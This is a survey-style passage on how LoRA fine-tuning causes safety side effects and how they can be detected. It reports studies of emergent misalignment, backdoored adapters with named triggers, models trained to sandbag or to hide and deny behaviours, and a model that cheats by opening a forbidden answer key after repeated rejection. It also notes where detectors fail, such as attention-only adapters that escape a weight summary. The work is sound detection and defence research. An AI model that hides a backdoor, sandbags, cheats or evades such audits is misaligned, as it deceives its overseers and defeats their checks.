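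The choice of requests also contributed to the nearly perfect separation. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe could tell them apart partly by style. On requests from new sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models, and median retention at the end of the request was 0.84 where refusals had weakened. That is well above the 0.46 just before the answer, but it suggests that training can slightly blur the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

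### Broad misalignment after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They found such answers in about 20% of GPT-4o's responses, but in only about 5% of those from an open Qwen model. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) describes the results as including anti-human responses, extremely harmful desires and deception.

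Cundy suggested that LoRA itself might be responsible for the misalignment that follows training on insecure code. A small adapter has limited room to learn a new skill, so the easiest way to produce insecure code may be to amplify a malicious persona already in the model. If so, misalignment should be greatest at intermediate ranks, because a very small adapter learns too little and a very large one can learn the skill directly. Cundy tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512, and misalignment peaked at around rank 50. However, the overall rate was only about 2%, most of the effect came from two questions, and the largest adapters still caused some misalignment. Cundy could not compare these results with full fine-tuning because of memory limits.

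Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, made that comparison on Qwen2.5-32B. They trained the model on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, such as programs open to database attacks, with no mention of the flaws. The control set contained the same requests with secure code as the answers. They also trained the model on harmful medical advice, with good advice as the control. The table gives the share of answers to eight open-ended questions, none about code, that a judge rated as both coherent and misaligned.

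| Training data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (four runs) | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code (four runs) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Harmful medical advice (one run) | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice (one run) | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Training on insecure code produced broad misalignment only with LoRA. The fully fine-tuned model did learn to write insecure code, but it also often answered ordinary questions in code, which could have hidden misalignment. However, when Drake and Eberstadt used prompts that made a related coding model answer in prose about 90% of the time, at most 1.8% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned.

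The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning disappears with harmful medical advice, which led to broader misalignment under both methods. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that giving openly harmful advice is already close to general misalignment, so a model that learns one ends up near the other. They suggest that insecure code is further away, and that full fine-tuning is flexible enough to learn it as a separate skill. This explanation fits their results, but their direct measure of closeness only weakly distinguished the datasets.

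There is better evidence that a malicious persona is involved. Drake and Eberstadt used misaligned and aligned answers to make a steering vector, which they treated as a persona direction. Adding it to models that had never trained on insecure code raised misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. LoRA training on insecure code moved the model towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved it away. When they repeated the measurement on a separate set of answers, both methods moved the chat model away from the persona direction, and full fine-tuning moved it further.

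The LoRA result is also fragile. One of five training runs produced no more misalignment than its secure-code control, and models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed little misalignment at any rank. In the 32-billion model, misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, without the peak at middle ranks seen in Cundy's test. At a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and caused no misalignment, so the effect of rank depends on how far the training goes.

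These results complicate the advice to keep the rank low, because a low rank can limit one side effect and make another worse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank 1 best protected a model's reasoning when they trained it to refuse, but in Drake and Eberstadt's main comparison, rank 1 caused the most misalignment.

### Is LoRA safer than full fine-tuning?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether LoRA or full fine-tuning does more damage. Cao and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on instruction-style data weakened refusals much more than LoRA did. For Llama 3.1 8B, harmful compliance averaged 76% after full fine-tuning and 44% after LoRA. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 52% and 27%. Drake and Eberstadt found that LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning when the training data was insecure code.

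But Cao and colleagues measured answers to harmful requests, while Drake and Eberstadt measured malicious answers to innocent questions, and a model can get worse on one measure without getting worse on the other. In Drake and Eberstadt's chat model, training on secure code moved the hidden states further along the refusal direction than training on insecure code did, yet caused almost no broad misalignment.

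The training set-ups differed too. Cao and colleagues attached LoRA only to the attention matrices and used a learning rate twenty times that of Drake and Eberstadt's main LoRA runs. This evidence doesn't show that either method is safer in general. A developer who switches between them should repeat the tests for both kinds of side effect.

### Predicting how far a trait will spread

If a model learns to give unsafe medical advice, how often will it give unsafe advice about home repairs? Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the first rate largely predicts the second. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion weights to be unsafe or sycophantic on one subject, then measured the same trait on others. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a straight line:

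z(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × z(rate on the training subject)

Here z is the function used to calculate d'. The slope, β, shows how strongly the second rate rises with the first. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.8, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 31% of home-repair questions. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to about 62%.

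The same line often fitted models from different families. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line without one model and used it to predict that model's results. The median R², a measure on which 1 is a perfect prediction, was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo 3 7B had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A developer can use the line to make a first estimate for a new model, but still needs to test that model on other subjects.

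The slope hardly varied with common training settings. For Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13. This agrees with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that openly harmful advice spreads under both methods. Lower learning rates and shorter training reduced the spread, but mainly because the model learned less of the trait.

The choice of layers made more difference. Unsafe behaviour usually spread less when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three, with a lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons. For spread from medicine to extreme sports, for example, OLMo's slope was 0.69 with the last three layers, 0.82 with all layers and 1.15 with the first three. Training only the last layers could help a developer confine a trait to one subject, but it did not work for sycophancy. Models that learned to flatter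 people who asked legal questions flattered people on other subjects about as often, whichever layers were trained.

### A side effect that reduced misbehaviour

Side effects can also be welcome. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, studied Gemma 3 27B, whose replies become increasingly distressed when a user keeps rejecting its answers. After four rejections of its answers to ordinary requests, a judge rated the frustration in its final reply at 4.6 out of 10, compared with 0.3 in similar conversations without rejection. The ratings describe what the model writes, and the researchers do not assume that it feels anything.

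Rejection also made the model misbehave more often. After seven rejections, Jhaveri and colleagues gave it a chance to misbehave, for instance by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle or by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved 65% of the time, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening the answer key.

They then trained five adapters to make the model less frustrated. They trained three on the model's own correct solutions to maths problems, narrated in a calm or neutral tone. The data for two of these also included examples of finding and fixing a planted error. The fourth adapter used the character training developed by Maiya and colleagues to create a joyful persona, and the fifth was trained on documents that present failure in a more positive light.

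An adapted model that writes more calmly also makes the conversation calmer, which could itself reduce misbehaviour. To rule this out, Jhaveri and colleagues gave every version the same conversation histories, written by the original model. All five adapters still reduced misbehaviour.

| Training | Change in misbehaviour | Ability to correct errors |
|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions and error fixing | −18.5 points | Slightly better |
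| Neutral solutions and error fixing | −16.3 points | About the same |
| Calm solutions only | −11.7 points | Slightly worse |
| Joyful persona | −29.2 points | Worse |
| Documents about failure | −39.1 points | Much worse |

The two adapters that reduced misbehaviour most also did the most damage. With the joyful persona, the model caught 24.5% of planted errors, down from 40.5%. This may be because a model that stays cheerful about failure is less likely to notice it, though the experiment doesn't establish that. Adding examples of error correction to the calm solutions avoided this damage, and accuracy on the maths problems themselves did not change.

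Lower frustration may not be what improved the behaviour. The adapters also reduced misbehaviour after neutral conversations, and only the two most damaging ones clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour that followed rejection. Steering the original model towards desperation did not increase misbehaviour, although the researchers steered it only weakly. All results come from one model, and the joyful persona and the documents about failure were each tried in only one training run.

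### When safety scores mislead

Training an adapter for one task can make a safety test overstate how harmful the model is. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained LoRA adapters on tasks that included ARC, a set of school science questions with one-letter answers. Some of the adapted models then answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. With the adapter that scored best on ARC, Qwen3-8B's apparent rate of harmful answers rose from 7% to 36%. Much of this increase may reflect the model's inability to write a normal answer.

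Judges can also disagree about coherent answers, because some check for harmful content and others for refusals. An answer that discusses a dangerous request without giving usable instructions can be safe without being a refusal. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca, the share of answers that Llama Guard classed as harmful fell between the first and fifth pass through the data, while the share that another judge classed as compliant rose. A developer could therefore conclude that the model had become safer or less safe, depending on which judge they used.

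The results also depend on which requests are used to test the model. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on BeaverTails-Intent. Safety also varied with the length of training, generally getting worse during the first one or two passes through the data and then improving. Cao and colleagues stopped after 1,600 examples, about an eighth of one pass through the Alpaca data used here, so longer training might have changed their results.

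Cao and colleagues guarded against some of these problems. Two judge models from different families labelled every answer, with a separate category for incoherent text. They agreed on whether the answer complied for 98.7% of answers from the main LoRA models and 93.3% of those from fully fine-tuned models, which were less fluent. No people checked the labels, so mistakes shared by both judges could have gone unnoticed.

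Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity shows how poorly another language model predicts a text, and a high value can be a sign that the answers no longer make sense. Reading a sample of the answers would catch the one-letter replies just as well.

### Repairing an adapter after training

Several methods try to restore refusals by editing the adapter's weights, without further training. They start from the difference between two published versions of the same model:

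V = W(chat) − W(pretrained)

The chat model learned to refuse during post-training, so the main directions in V should include those that matter for safety. SafeLoRA projects an adapter's update onto these directions in selected layers and removes the rest. Ao, Dong and colleagues propose SPLoRA in *Safe Pruning LoRA*. This method deletes the adapter entirely from the layers where such a projection would change it most, usually ten layers.

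Ao and colleagues tested SPLoRA on a Llama 2 7B model that had been trained on harmless Alpaca data. SPLoRA reduced the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from 25.2% to 4.6%, compared with a reduction to 7.4% for SafeLoRA. After SPLoRA was applied, the model's answers to ordinary requests matched the reference answers about as well as before.

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, use a gentler edit. They split the adapter's update into four parts, according to whether each part takes its input from the main directions in V, sends its output to them, does both, or does neither. CSULoRA keeps the part that does both and multiplies each of the others by

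1 / (1 + E / (K + 0.05T))

where E, K and T are the sums of the squared numbers in that part, in the part it keeps, and in the whole update. Suppose the kept part accounts for 20% of the total and the part that does neither for 50%. The second part shrinks to a third of its size, because 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 2. A part that accounts for only 15% keeps 62.5% of its size. The method therefore weakens large departures from V most, without deleting anything completely.

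To compare repairs, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two models on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 unsafe ones, which is a harder test than training on harmless data alone. They also included RESTA, which adds a set of "safety" weights back into the model. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models did not refuse and their average score on IFEval, which tests how well they follow instructions.

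| Version | Llama 3.2 3B: not refused | Llama 3.2 3B: IFEval | Gemma 3 4B: not refused | Gemma 3 4B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| LoRA, no repair | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SPLoRA | 52.3% | 81.2% | 50.2% | 86.8% |
| RESTA | 5.2% | 66.5% | 6.5% | 63.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

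CSULoRA restored refusals in both models and kept most or all of the improvement in following instructions. SafeLoRA worked on Gemma but not on Llama, which shows that a repair that works on one model may do almost nothing on another. SPLoRA worked on neither, although in Ao and colleagues' own tests it had worked on Llama 2 when the training data included 100 harmful examples. The later comparison used different models, more unsafe data and the rival methods' default settings, so it doesn't prove that CSULoRA is always better.

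Repairs can also remove some of what the adapter was supposed to learn. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied SafeLoRA to Llama 3.1 8B after training it on science questions, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 69.9% even with the most accurate settings, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 3.6% to 6.7%. But SafeLoRA improved both accuracy and safety for Qwen3-4B trained on GSM8K.

None of these comparisons reports how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Ao, Marchenko Breneur and their colleagues also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so an incoherent answer would count as a failure to refuse. A developer who uses one of these repairs should measure over-refusal and read some of the answers.

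Another weakness is that V contains everything post-training changed, including the chat format. Drake and Eberstadt measured a similar difference in hidden states and treated it as a general effect of post-training. All their fine-tuned chat models moved back towards the pretrained model by about the same amount, whether or not they became misaligned. A repair based on V might therefore miss the kind of misalignment that training on insecure code causes.

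Blocking the misaligned persona during training can backfire too. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a seven-billion-weight model away from the persona while fully fine-tuning it on harmful medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. They suggest that training compensated for the steering by pushing the model harder towards the persona. Inoculation prompting worked better for the LoRA trained on insecure code, reducing misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. This method adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, so the model can produce it with less reliance on a malicious persona.

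## Can an adapter's effect be read from its weights or from the model's internal states?

An adapter's effect can be partly read from its weights or from the model's internal states, depending on how much the reader wants to know. Some methods show only that an adapter looks unusual, others identify the kind of training that produced it, and a few describe its effect in words.

All these ways of reading an adapter's effect require access to the model's weights. Anyone who has the adapter file can calculate the update BA directly. If the publisher has merged the adapter into the model, subtracting the original weights from the new ones recovers BA, apart from rounding errors.

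### What singular values measure

Many different pairs of B and A have the same product, so comparing the raw numbers in two adapter files reveals little. Singular value decomposition avoids this problem by rewriting the product as a sum:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term works like a rank-1 adapter that reads the input along direction v and shifts the output along direction u, in proportion to the singular value σ. The v directions are at right angles to one another, as are the u directions, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest.

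The table gives five statistics that researchers calculate from an update, with values for two invented rank-4 updates. Each update's singular values add up to 10.

| Statistic | What it measures | Values 7, 1, 1, 1 | Values 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ₁ | Strength of the strongest term | 7 | 2.5 |
| Norm, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) | Overall size | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Concentration, σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) | Share of the strongest term | 70% | 25% |
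| Entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each term's share | How evenly the terms share the change | 0.94 | 1.39 |
| Kurtosis of the numbers in BA | Whether a few numbers are unusually large | Depends on u and v | Depends on u and v |

### Detecting poisoned adapters

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Ordinary testing usually misses it because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked for backdoors without running the model. They calculated the five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one late layer, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. A simple classifier then learned to separate 400 harmless adapters from 100 poisoned ones.

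The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Each classifier correctly labelled all 50 new harmless and 50 new poisoned adapters for its model. No single statistic would have been enough. The best one differed between models, and the overall size of the update was a poor guide.

However, the test was fairly easy. All the poisoned adapters used one of two triggers, the odd token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:". The harmless test adapters came from four datasets that the classifier had already seen in training, although the examples were new. None of the 50 harmless adapters caused a false alarm, but with so few adapters, the real false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%, which would mean up to about 600 false alarms on a site with 10,000 harmless adapters. The test also didn't include an attacker who knew about the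 detector.

A positive result doesn't show what the adapter does. The backdoor was meant to produce the word "HACK". For one matrix in Llama, the researchers compared the strongest output direction, u₁, with the tokens in the model's vocabulary. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, a form of "HACK" ranked about fifth on average among the best-matching tokens. At 1%, it was usually missing from the top 20.

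### Identifying the kind of training

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tried to identify what an adapter's training had rewarded. The study used 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. Ten "healthy" adapters learned to imitate the answers that people had preferred in a public dataset. Another 14 were trained using DPO with the preferences reversed, so that eight learned to favour harmful answers and six unhelpful ones. Paul made most of the rest by converting steering vectors into adapters, without training.

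A classifier using the singular values and the output directions perfectly separated every pair of adapter groups. The hardest comparison was between the harmful and the unhelpful DPO adapters, whose training differed only in the data. The size of the update reflected how long training had lasted but not what it had rewarded, which showed in the output directions and the spread of the singular values.

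These tests were very small, with five test adapters in the comparison of harmful and unhelpful adapters and 11 in the comparison of healthy and altered ones. In the second comparison, all the healthy adapters learned by imitation and none by DPO, so the classifier may have recognised the training method instead of the harm. A control group trained with DPO on the original preferences would help to separate the two explanations.

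Another of Paul's results makes this explanation more plausible. A classifier trained to tell DPO adapters from healthy ones rated every adapter made from a steering vector as healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. Yet the steering adapters had damaged the model so badly that it could no longer write coherent text.

Paul also compared the classifier's scores for 24 adapters with how often they complied with 330 dangerous requests, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The adapters trained to favour harmful answers complied with 26.6% of the requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones. The classifier also marked the adapters trained to favour unhelpful answers as altered, but they complied with only 15.3%. A high score is therefore a reason to test an adapter, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the adapter is. *W2T* (2026), a study of how to predict an adapter's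 properties from its weights, recommends using such tools as aids and not as definitive judgements of safety or intent.

### A one-page summary of the weights

A user who has ordered a change needs to know whether the adapter does anything else. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether a language model could tell from a single page. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial" made the model write code that contacted an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

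A program summarised the change in the weights as two tables of words:

- **Directions.** The program found the strongest output directions of the change in each layer and listed the tokens that matched them best.
- **Replacements.** The program took 115 tokens from correct answers and passed each one separately through part of the last layer, using the old weights and then the new ones. It listed the tokens that the change made more likely. In one backdoored model, "invalid" became more likely where the model was about to write "test".

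GPT-6 Astra then read the page, six example tasks and a short description of the intended change, and judged whether the model did anything else that affected security. For comparison, it also read a page made by running both models on the six tasks with their correct answers. This second page listed tokens to which the new model gave at least twice the probability that the other model did. None of the tasks contained the trigger.

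| Model | Backdoored, flagged from weights | Backdoored, flagged from outputs | Clean, flagged from weights | Clean, flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| LoRA | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

In a larger test of fully fine-tuned models, the weight summary led to seven false alarms among 320 clean versions.

The summary failed on adapters because Bulut had attached them only to attention matrices. The replacements table was empty because it examines the block in the last layer that transforms each token separately, which the adapters left unchanged. The directions table covers the matrices through which attention adds information to the hidden state, but not the query and key matrices. Those determine how much attention each earlier token receives, and their effect depends on the surrounding text. A form of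 "invalid" appeared on only seven of the 48 backdoored pages, and nothing there linked it to web addresses.

The output comparison worked without the trigger because the backdoor also affected ordinary requests. The backdoored models almost always wrote the correct address when the trigger was absent, but many gave "invalid" a higher probability than before. Someone reading only the finished code would not have seen that increase.

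Bulut's result is compatible with the perfect scores of the classifiers that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained. Those classifiers learned from 100 known poisoned adapters per model, whereas GPT-6 Astra had no such examples and had to explain the change as well as detect it. The base models and backdoors also differed, and nobody has tried both methods on the same adapters. Bulut's zero is therefore evidence against one kind of summary, not against reading adapters from their weights in general.

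When the brief said that the redirect to ".invalid" was intended, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47 fully fine-tuned models with the backdoor. The weights alone can't show whether such a change is an attack or a paid-for feature.

### Differences in hidden states

Running a model on a text reveals changes that depend on context, including those made by attention. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared hidden states before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text unrelated to the training. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated

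δ = average of (hidden state in the fine-tuned model − hidden state in the original)

at the middle layer. They then interpreted δ in two ways, by finding the tokens it matched and by using it as a steering vector to exaggerate whatever the training had added.

One of their models had learned to give risky financial advice. The tokens that matched δ included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers added δ to the hidden states and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began "Triple the risk to make returns?"

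They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. A GPT-5 agent received these results and could also question the original and fine-tuned models. Compared with agents that could only question the models, it did more than twice as well at identifying the broad purpose of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The trace seems to come from whatever all the training examples have in common. If every example concerns finance, the model can lower its training error by favouring finance on every input. Gröger and colleagues' finding that constant vectors produce most of the effect of adapters for persona, language or format fits this explanation. When Minder and colleagues removed the constant part, their models did worse on their training data and better on unrelated text.

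But the trace was much weaker when the training data also covered unrelated subjects, as data for a general assistant usually do. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained research models may be unrealistically easy to read. An adapter that a company trains on a few hundred examples of one behaviour may be more like these research models than like a general assistant, though the researchers did not test commercial adapters.

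Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, compared hidden states with weights on the same adapters. They trained one adapter to play a text-based household game and follow a hidden rule, which was to type "inventory" just before each winning move. When they matched the weight update with the vocabulary, the words for their hidden rules ranked first even for a game-playing adapter without such a rule. They had more success with the differences in hidden states, after subtracting the average for three adapters trained on the game. "Inventory" then ranked first for the adapter with that rule, and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. They chose the layer after seeing the results, so the method might do less well on a new adapter.

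### How introspection adapters work

Another approach is to train a model to describe how its own behaviour has changed. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a LoRA that makes fine-tuned models answer questions such as "What topic have you been trained on?" Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to larger models and far more varied behaviour. Their procedure has five steps:

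1. **Train models with known behaviours.** Starting from one original model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, they prepared up to 682 behaviour adapters. One made the model always choose the cheapest home, for example, and another made it play down fire risks.
2. **Write the correct descriptions.** They paired general questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, with answers in the first person that describe the known behaviour.
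3. **Train one shared adapter.** At each training step they combined the original weights, a frozen behaviour adapter and the new introspection adapter: W + ΔW(behaviour) + ΔW(introspection). Only the last term changed. Because the same introspection adapter had to produce a different answer for each behaviour, memorising one description would not work.
4. **Reduce invented answers.** They collected descriptions from models held out of the previous step and had another model score their accuracy. They then used DPO to favour accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.
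5. **Apply it to a new model.** An auditor adds the finished introspection adapter to a fine-tuned version of the same original model and asks what it does.

A version without step 4 correctly described new behaviours from familiar categories 37.7% of the time with a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model and 77.3% of the time with a 14-billion-weight one. Without the introspection adapter, models of all sizes did so less than 10% of the time.

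Shenoy and colleagues then tested the introspection adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to deny having them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified 59% of the behaviours, compared with 53% using the next best tool. The investigator could make ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as a success.

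The introspection adapter also helped with nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. For seven of these models, at least one of the five guesses summarising the adapter's answers identified the loss of refusals. The adapter never mentioned the code.

Introspection adapters may elicit an existing capability rather than add a new one. A rank-1 adapter on a single layer of Qwen3 14B performed 69% as well as a rank-16 adapter on every layer. An adapter this small probably can't identify the behaviour by itself, which suggests that most of the information was already in the hidden states. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect in any stricter sense.

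### False reports

The introspection adapter's main weakness is that it can make a model report behaviours that the model does not have. When Shenoy and colleagues added the adapter to the original model, many of these false reports described behaviours from the adapter's training set.

They also tested two models that sandbag, meaning they underperform on purpose. The introspection adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from these models and in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't sandbag, so a single report is weak evidence. They had no harmless fine-tuned Llama models as a control, so the typical false-report rate for an ordinary adapter is unknown.

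Including many harmless behaviours in the training data reduced the share of correct descriptions on AuditBench from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it biased the adapter towards harmless answers.

Asking about a specific behaviour may be more reliable than asking an open question. In a separate experiment, Shenoy and colleagues included yes-or-no questions in the training, and the model then judged with over 90% accuracy whether it had a given behaviour. This could help a buyer check a publisher's description of an adapter, but it wouldn't reveal a change that nobody thought to ask about.

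### Changes that nobody trained in on purpose

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues applied the method to side effects. They downloaded 213 adapters for Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B from Hugging Face, most apparently made for purposes unrelated to safety research. A judge model rated each adapted model's compliance with 1,523 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. For each of 13 categories, such as fraud or cyberattacks, the correct answer was "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier", depending on how the score differed from the original model's.

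They also redesigned the introspection adapter. The standard version receives only the layer's input x, and its output is added to those of the original matrix and the behaviour adapter. The new "delta-aware" version receives the original output Wx and the behaviour adapter's contribution BAx as separate inputs, so it can respond directly to what the behaviour adapter changed.

The table shows how often each method gave the correct direction for adapters that were not in its training data. The probe reads the same models' hidden states.

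| Test | Always the commonest training answer | Probe | Standard introspection adapter | Delta-aware version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, familiar categories | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Gemma, familiar categories | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Qwen, new categories | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemma, new categories | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

The delta-aware version was the most accurate in all four tests, but only by one to eight points over giving the same answer every time. Accuracy slightly understates its value, because a method that always gives one answer can never find the less common cases. On a measure that weights the three answers equally, the delta-aware version scored 43.5 for Qwen on new categories, compared with 21.7 for the constant answer. For Gemma, the scores were 26.3 and 22.5.

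When the test used familiar adapters but new categories, the probe did better on average than either introspection adapter. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that introspection has no clear practical advantage for classification alone. Unlike a probe, an introspection adapter can write an explanation, and the same models wrote better explanations with these adapters than without them. At this level of accuracy, though, a developer who wants to know whether refusals have weakened should still measure them directly.

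### Recovering written instructions

Some developers train an adapter to replace a long instruction document. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues tried to recover the document from the adapter. They attached the adapter to its original model, froze both, and trained a second adapter to make the combined model write the document out. They then applied the second adapter to adapters for documents outside its training data.

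The table gives the share of the original instructions that appeared in the recovered text. The ranges cover two writers with slightly different training.

| Adapter being read | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to recite its document, 37 documents | 72–80% | 92% |
| Trained to recite its document, 41 other documents | 80–84% | 90–93% |
| Trained only on answers, same 41 documents | About 1% | 1–2% |

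For the 37 documents, attaching an adapter for a different document reduced recovery to about 2%, so the recovered text came from the adapter. Even the rank-16 adapters could reproduce their documents exactly, so rank didn't limit what an adapter could store. However, higher-rank adapters were easier for the writers to read.

The bottom row is the most relevant to behaviour shaping. Its adapters learned from answers the model wrote with the document in its prompt, and the document itself was never a training target. On 323 test tasks, these adapters gave the model 47 to 58% of the improvement that the document gave, so they had learned much of the behaviour. But the texts recovered from them produced no real improvement. In a smaller experiment, a writer trained specifically on such adapters recovered only about 7% of the instructions.

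For these adapters, the researchers had an AI agent run the original and adapted models side by side and describe the differences. In the household game, the agent's advice raised the original model's success rate from 25% to 58%, while the adapter itself raised it to 81%. But an agent given the wrong adapter wrote advice that raised the rate to 52%, because a capable model can work out much of how to play without help. Having the right adapter made a clear difference when the adapter's behaviour was arbitrary, as with the rule about "inventory". The agent correctly identified rules of this kind in 10 of 12 sessions.

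A plausible description is therefore not enough to show that a method has detected the adapter's effect. If an agent reports that a customer-service adapter makes answers "polite and helpful", the agent might have guessed this from the adapter's purpose. Running the same method on an unrelated adapter would show how much of the description is guesswork.

### Do these results apply to open, mild changes?

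Tests on hidden triggers probably overstate how well these methods would detect a small change in emphasis or refusal. A backdoor usually links an unusual input to an unusual output, such as "HACK" or an address ending in ".invalid". The kettle shop's adapter might leave a similar trace if it promotes one brand name, but there may be no distinctive word to find if it makes the chatbot leave out how noisy the kettles are.

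The statistics are also less useful for small refusal adapters. At rank 1, the strongest term is the only term, so concentration is always 100% and entropy is always zero. An adapter that makes a model refuse everything and one that makes it better at recognising harm could therefore have the same values. Their directions u and v might differ, and a developer could compare u with the model's refusal direction, but a match would not show whether the adapter had moved the threshold or improved discriminability.

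There is little direct evidence on mild changes, and most of it is discouraging. In Bulut's study, GPT-6 Astra detected none of the 12 models whose backdoor changed a single character of the web address. On the public adapters that Yoshida and colleagues collected, which are closer to everyday use, the introspection adapters were only slightly more accurate than giving the same answer every time. Shenoy and colleagues had some success with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. A version of their introspection adapter trained without DPO described this behaviour, and one other, in roughly a quarter of its answers. The rate fell to 8 to 10% when the behaviour was already present in the model used to train the introspection adapter.

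An open change is also easier to test from the model's answers. People search weights for backdoors mainly because they don't know the trigger, but a model that refuses more often or stresses different facts does so on ordinary requests. Comparing its answers with the adapter on and off measures the change directly. Reading the weights or hidden states is more useful for deciding which of many adapters to test first, or for suggesting subjects for the test questions.

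## Can a behaviour change be detected from answers alone?

A customer, auditor or journalist who uses a hosted model can only send it requests and read the answers. They can't switch an adapter off for comparison or open its file. They can still often show that a service has changed. They can also measure a change in behaviour if they ask about the right subjects, but it is much harder to find out what caused the change.

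### Testing whether two models are the same

An auditor needs other answers to compare the service's answers with. If the model is open, they can run the published weights themselves. Otherwise they can use answers they saved from the service earlier. Models usually generate text partly at random, so two batches of answers will differ even if nothing has changed. The auditor has to test whether the two batches differ more than chance would explain.

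Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and use that number as a measure of similarity. They then calculate

difference = average similarity within batch 1 + average similarity within batch 2 − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If both batches come from the same model, the measured difference should be close to zero. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the batches many times and recalculate the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the original one, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

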